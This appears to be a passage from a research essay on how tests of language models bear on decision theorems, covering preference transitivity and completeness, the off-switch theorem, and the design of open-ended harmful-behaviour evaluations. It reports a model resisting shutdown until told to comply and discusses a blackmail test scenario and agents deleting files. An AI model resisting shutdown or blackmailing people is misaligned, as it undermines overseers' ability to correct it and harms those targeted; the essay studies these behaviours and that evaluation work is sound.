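Tests can show how well a language model fits the assumptions of a theorem about ideal agents, but they can't refute the theorem, which only describes what follows from those assumptions. Thornley's theorems, for example, assume that preferences are transitive. Wang and colleagues tested whether models' preferences are transitive by measuring how often a model's pairwise choices among three tasks form a cycle. A model that chose between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Cycles were less common in more capable models, so theorems that assume transitivity may describe future models better than today's.

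Thornley's Second Theorem also assumes that preferences are complete. The many neutral answers that Mahajan and colleagues recorded don't by themselves show that models violate this assumption, because a model can answer "depends" when the question leaves out something important. To test the assumption, researchers would have to describe both options fully and then add a small bonus to one of them, as in Thornley's test for a preferential gap. Thornley defines a lack of preference in terms of random choice, but repeating the question in Mahajan and colleagues' setup wouldn't reveal it. They had each model always give its most likely answer, so even a model without a preference would give the same answer every time.

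An agent's good behaviour doesn't show that a theorem explains it. Under the off-switch theorem, a robot defers because it is unsure what the human wants and expects the human to know. GPT-5 stopped resisting shutdown once it was explicitly instructed to comply, but it may have learned in training to follow instructions. To support the theorem's explanation, a test would have to vary how much the model knows about what people want and show that it defers more when it knows less.

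To test whether a two-option result holds with more options, researchers would have to keep the scenario and instructions the same and add options a few at a time. Mahajan and colleagues come closest to this, but the answers they added only let a model avoid choosing. A version of the blackmail test could add a plea, then a request for more information, then full access to email, and report the blackmail rate after each addition. It should also record any other harmful action, because a model that switched from blackmail to deleting files would otherwise appear to have improved.

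Open-ended tests can reveal harmful behaviour in fewer runs when each harmful action is rare. Suppose an agent has 50 harmful actions available and takes each of them independently in one run out of a thousand. A tester looking for one particular action would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the agent does something harmful in about 5% of runs, so a tester who let it act freely and could recognise all 50 actions would need only about 60 runs for the same chance of seeing at least one. Recognising them is harder than checking which of two answers a model picked. Anthropic found most of its October cases in a review of past transcripts that it began in July and hadn't finished when it published the cases.
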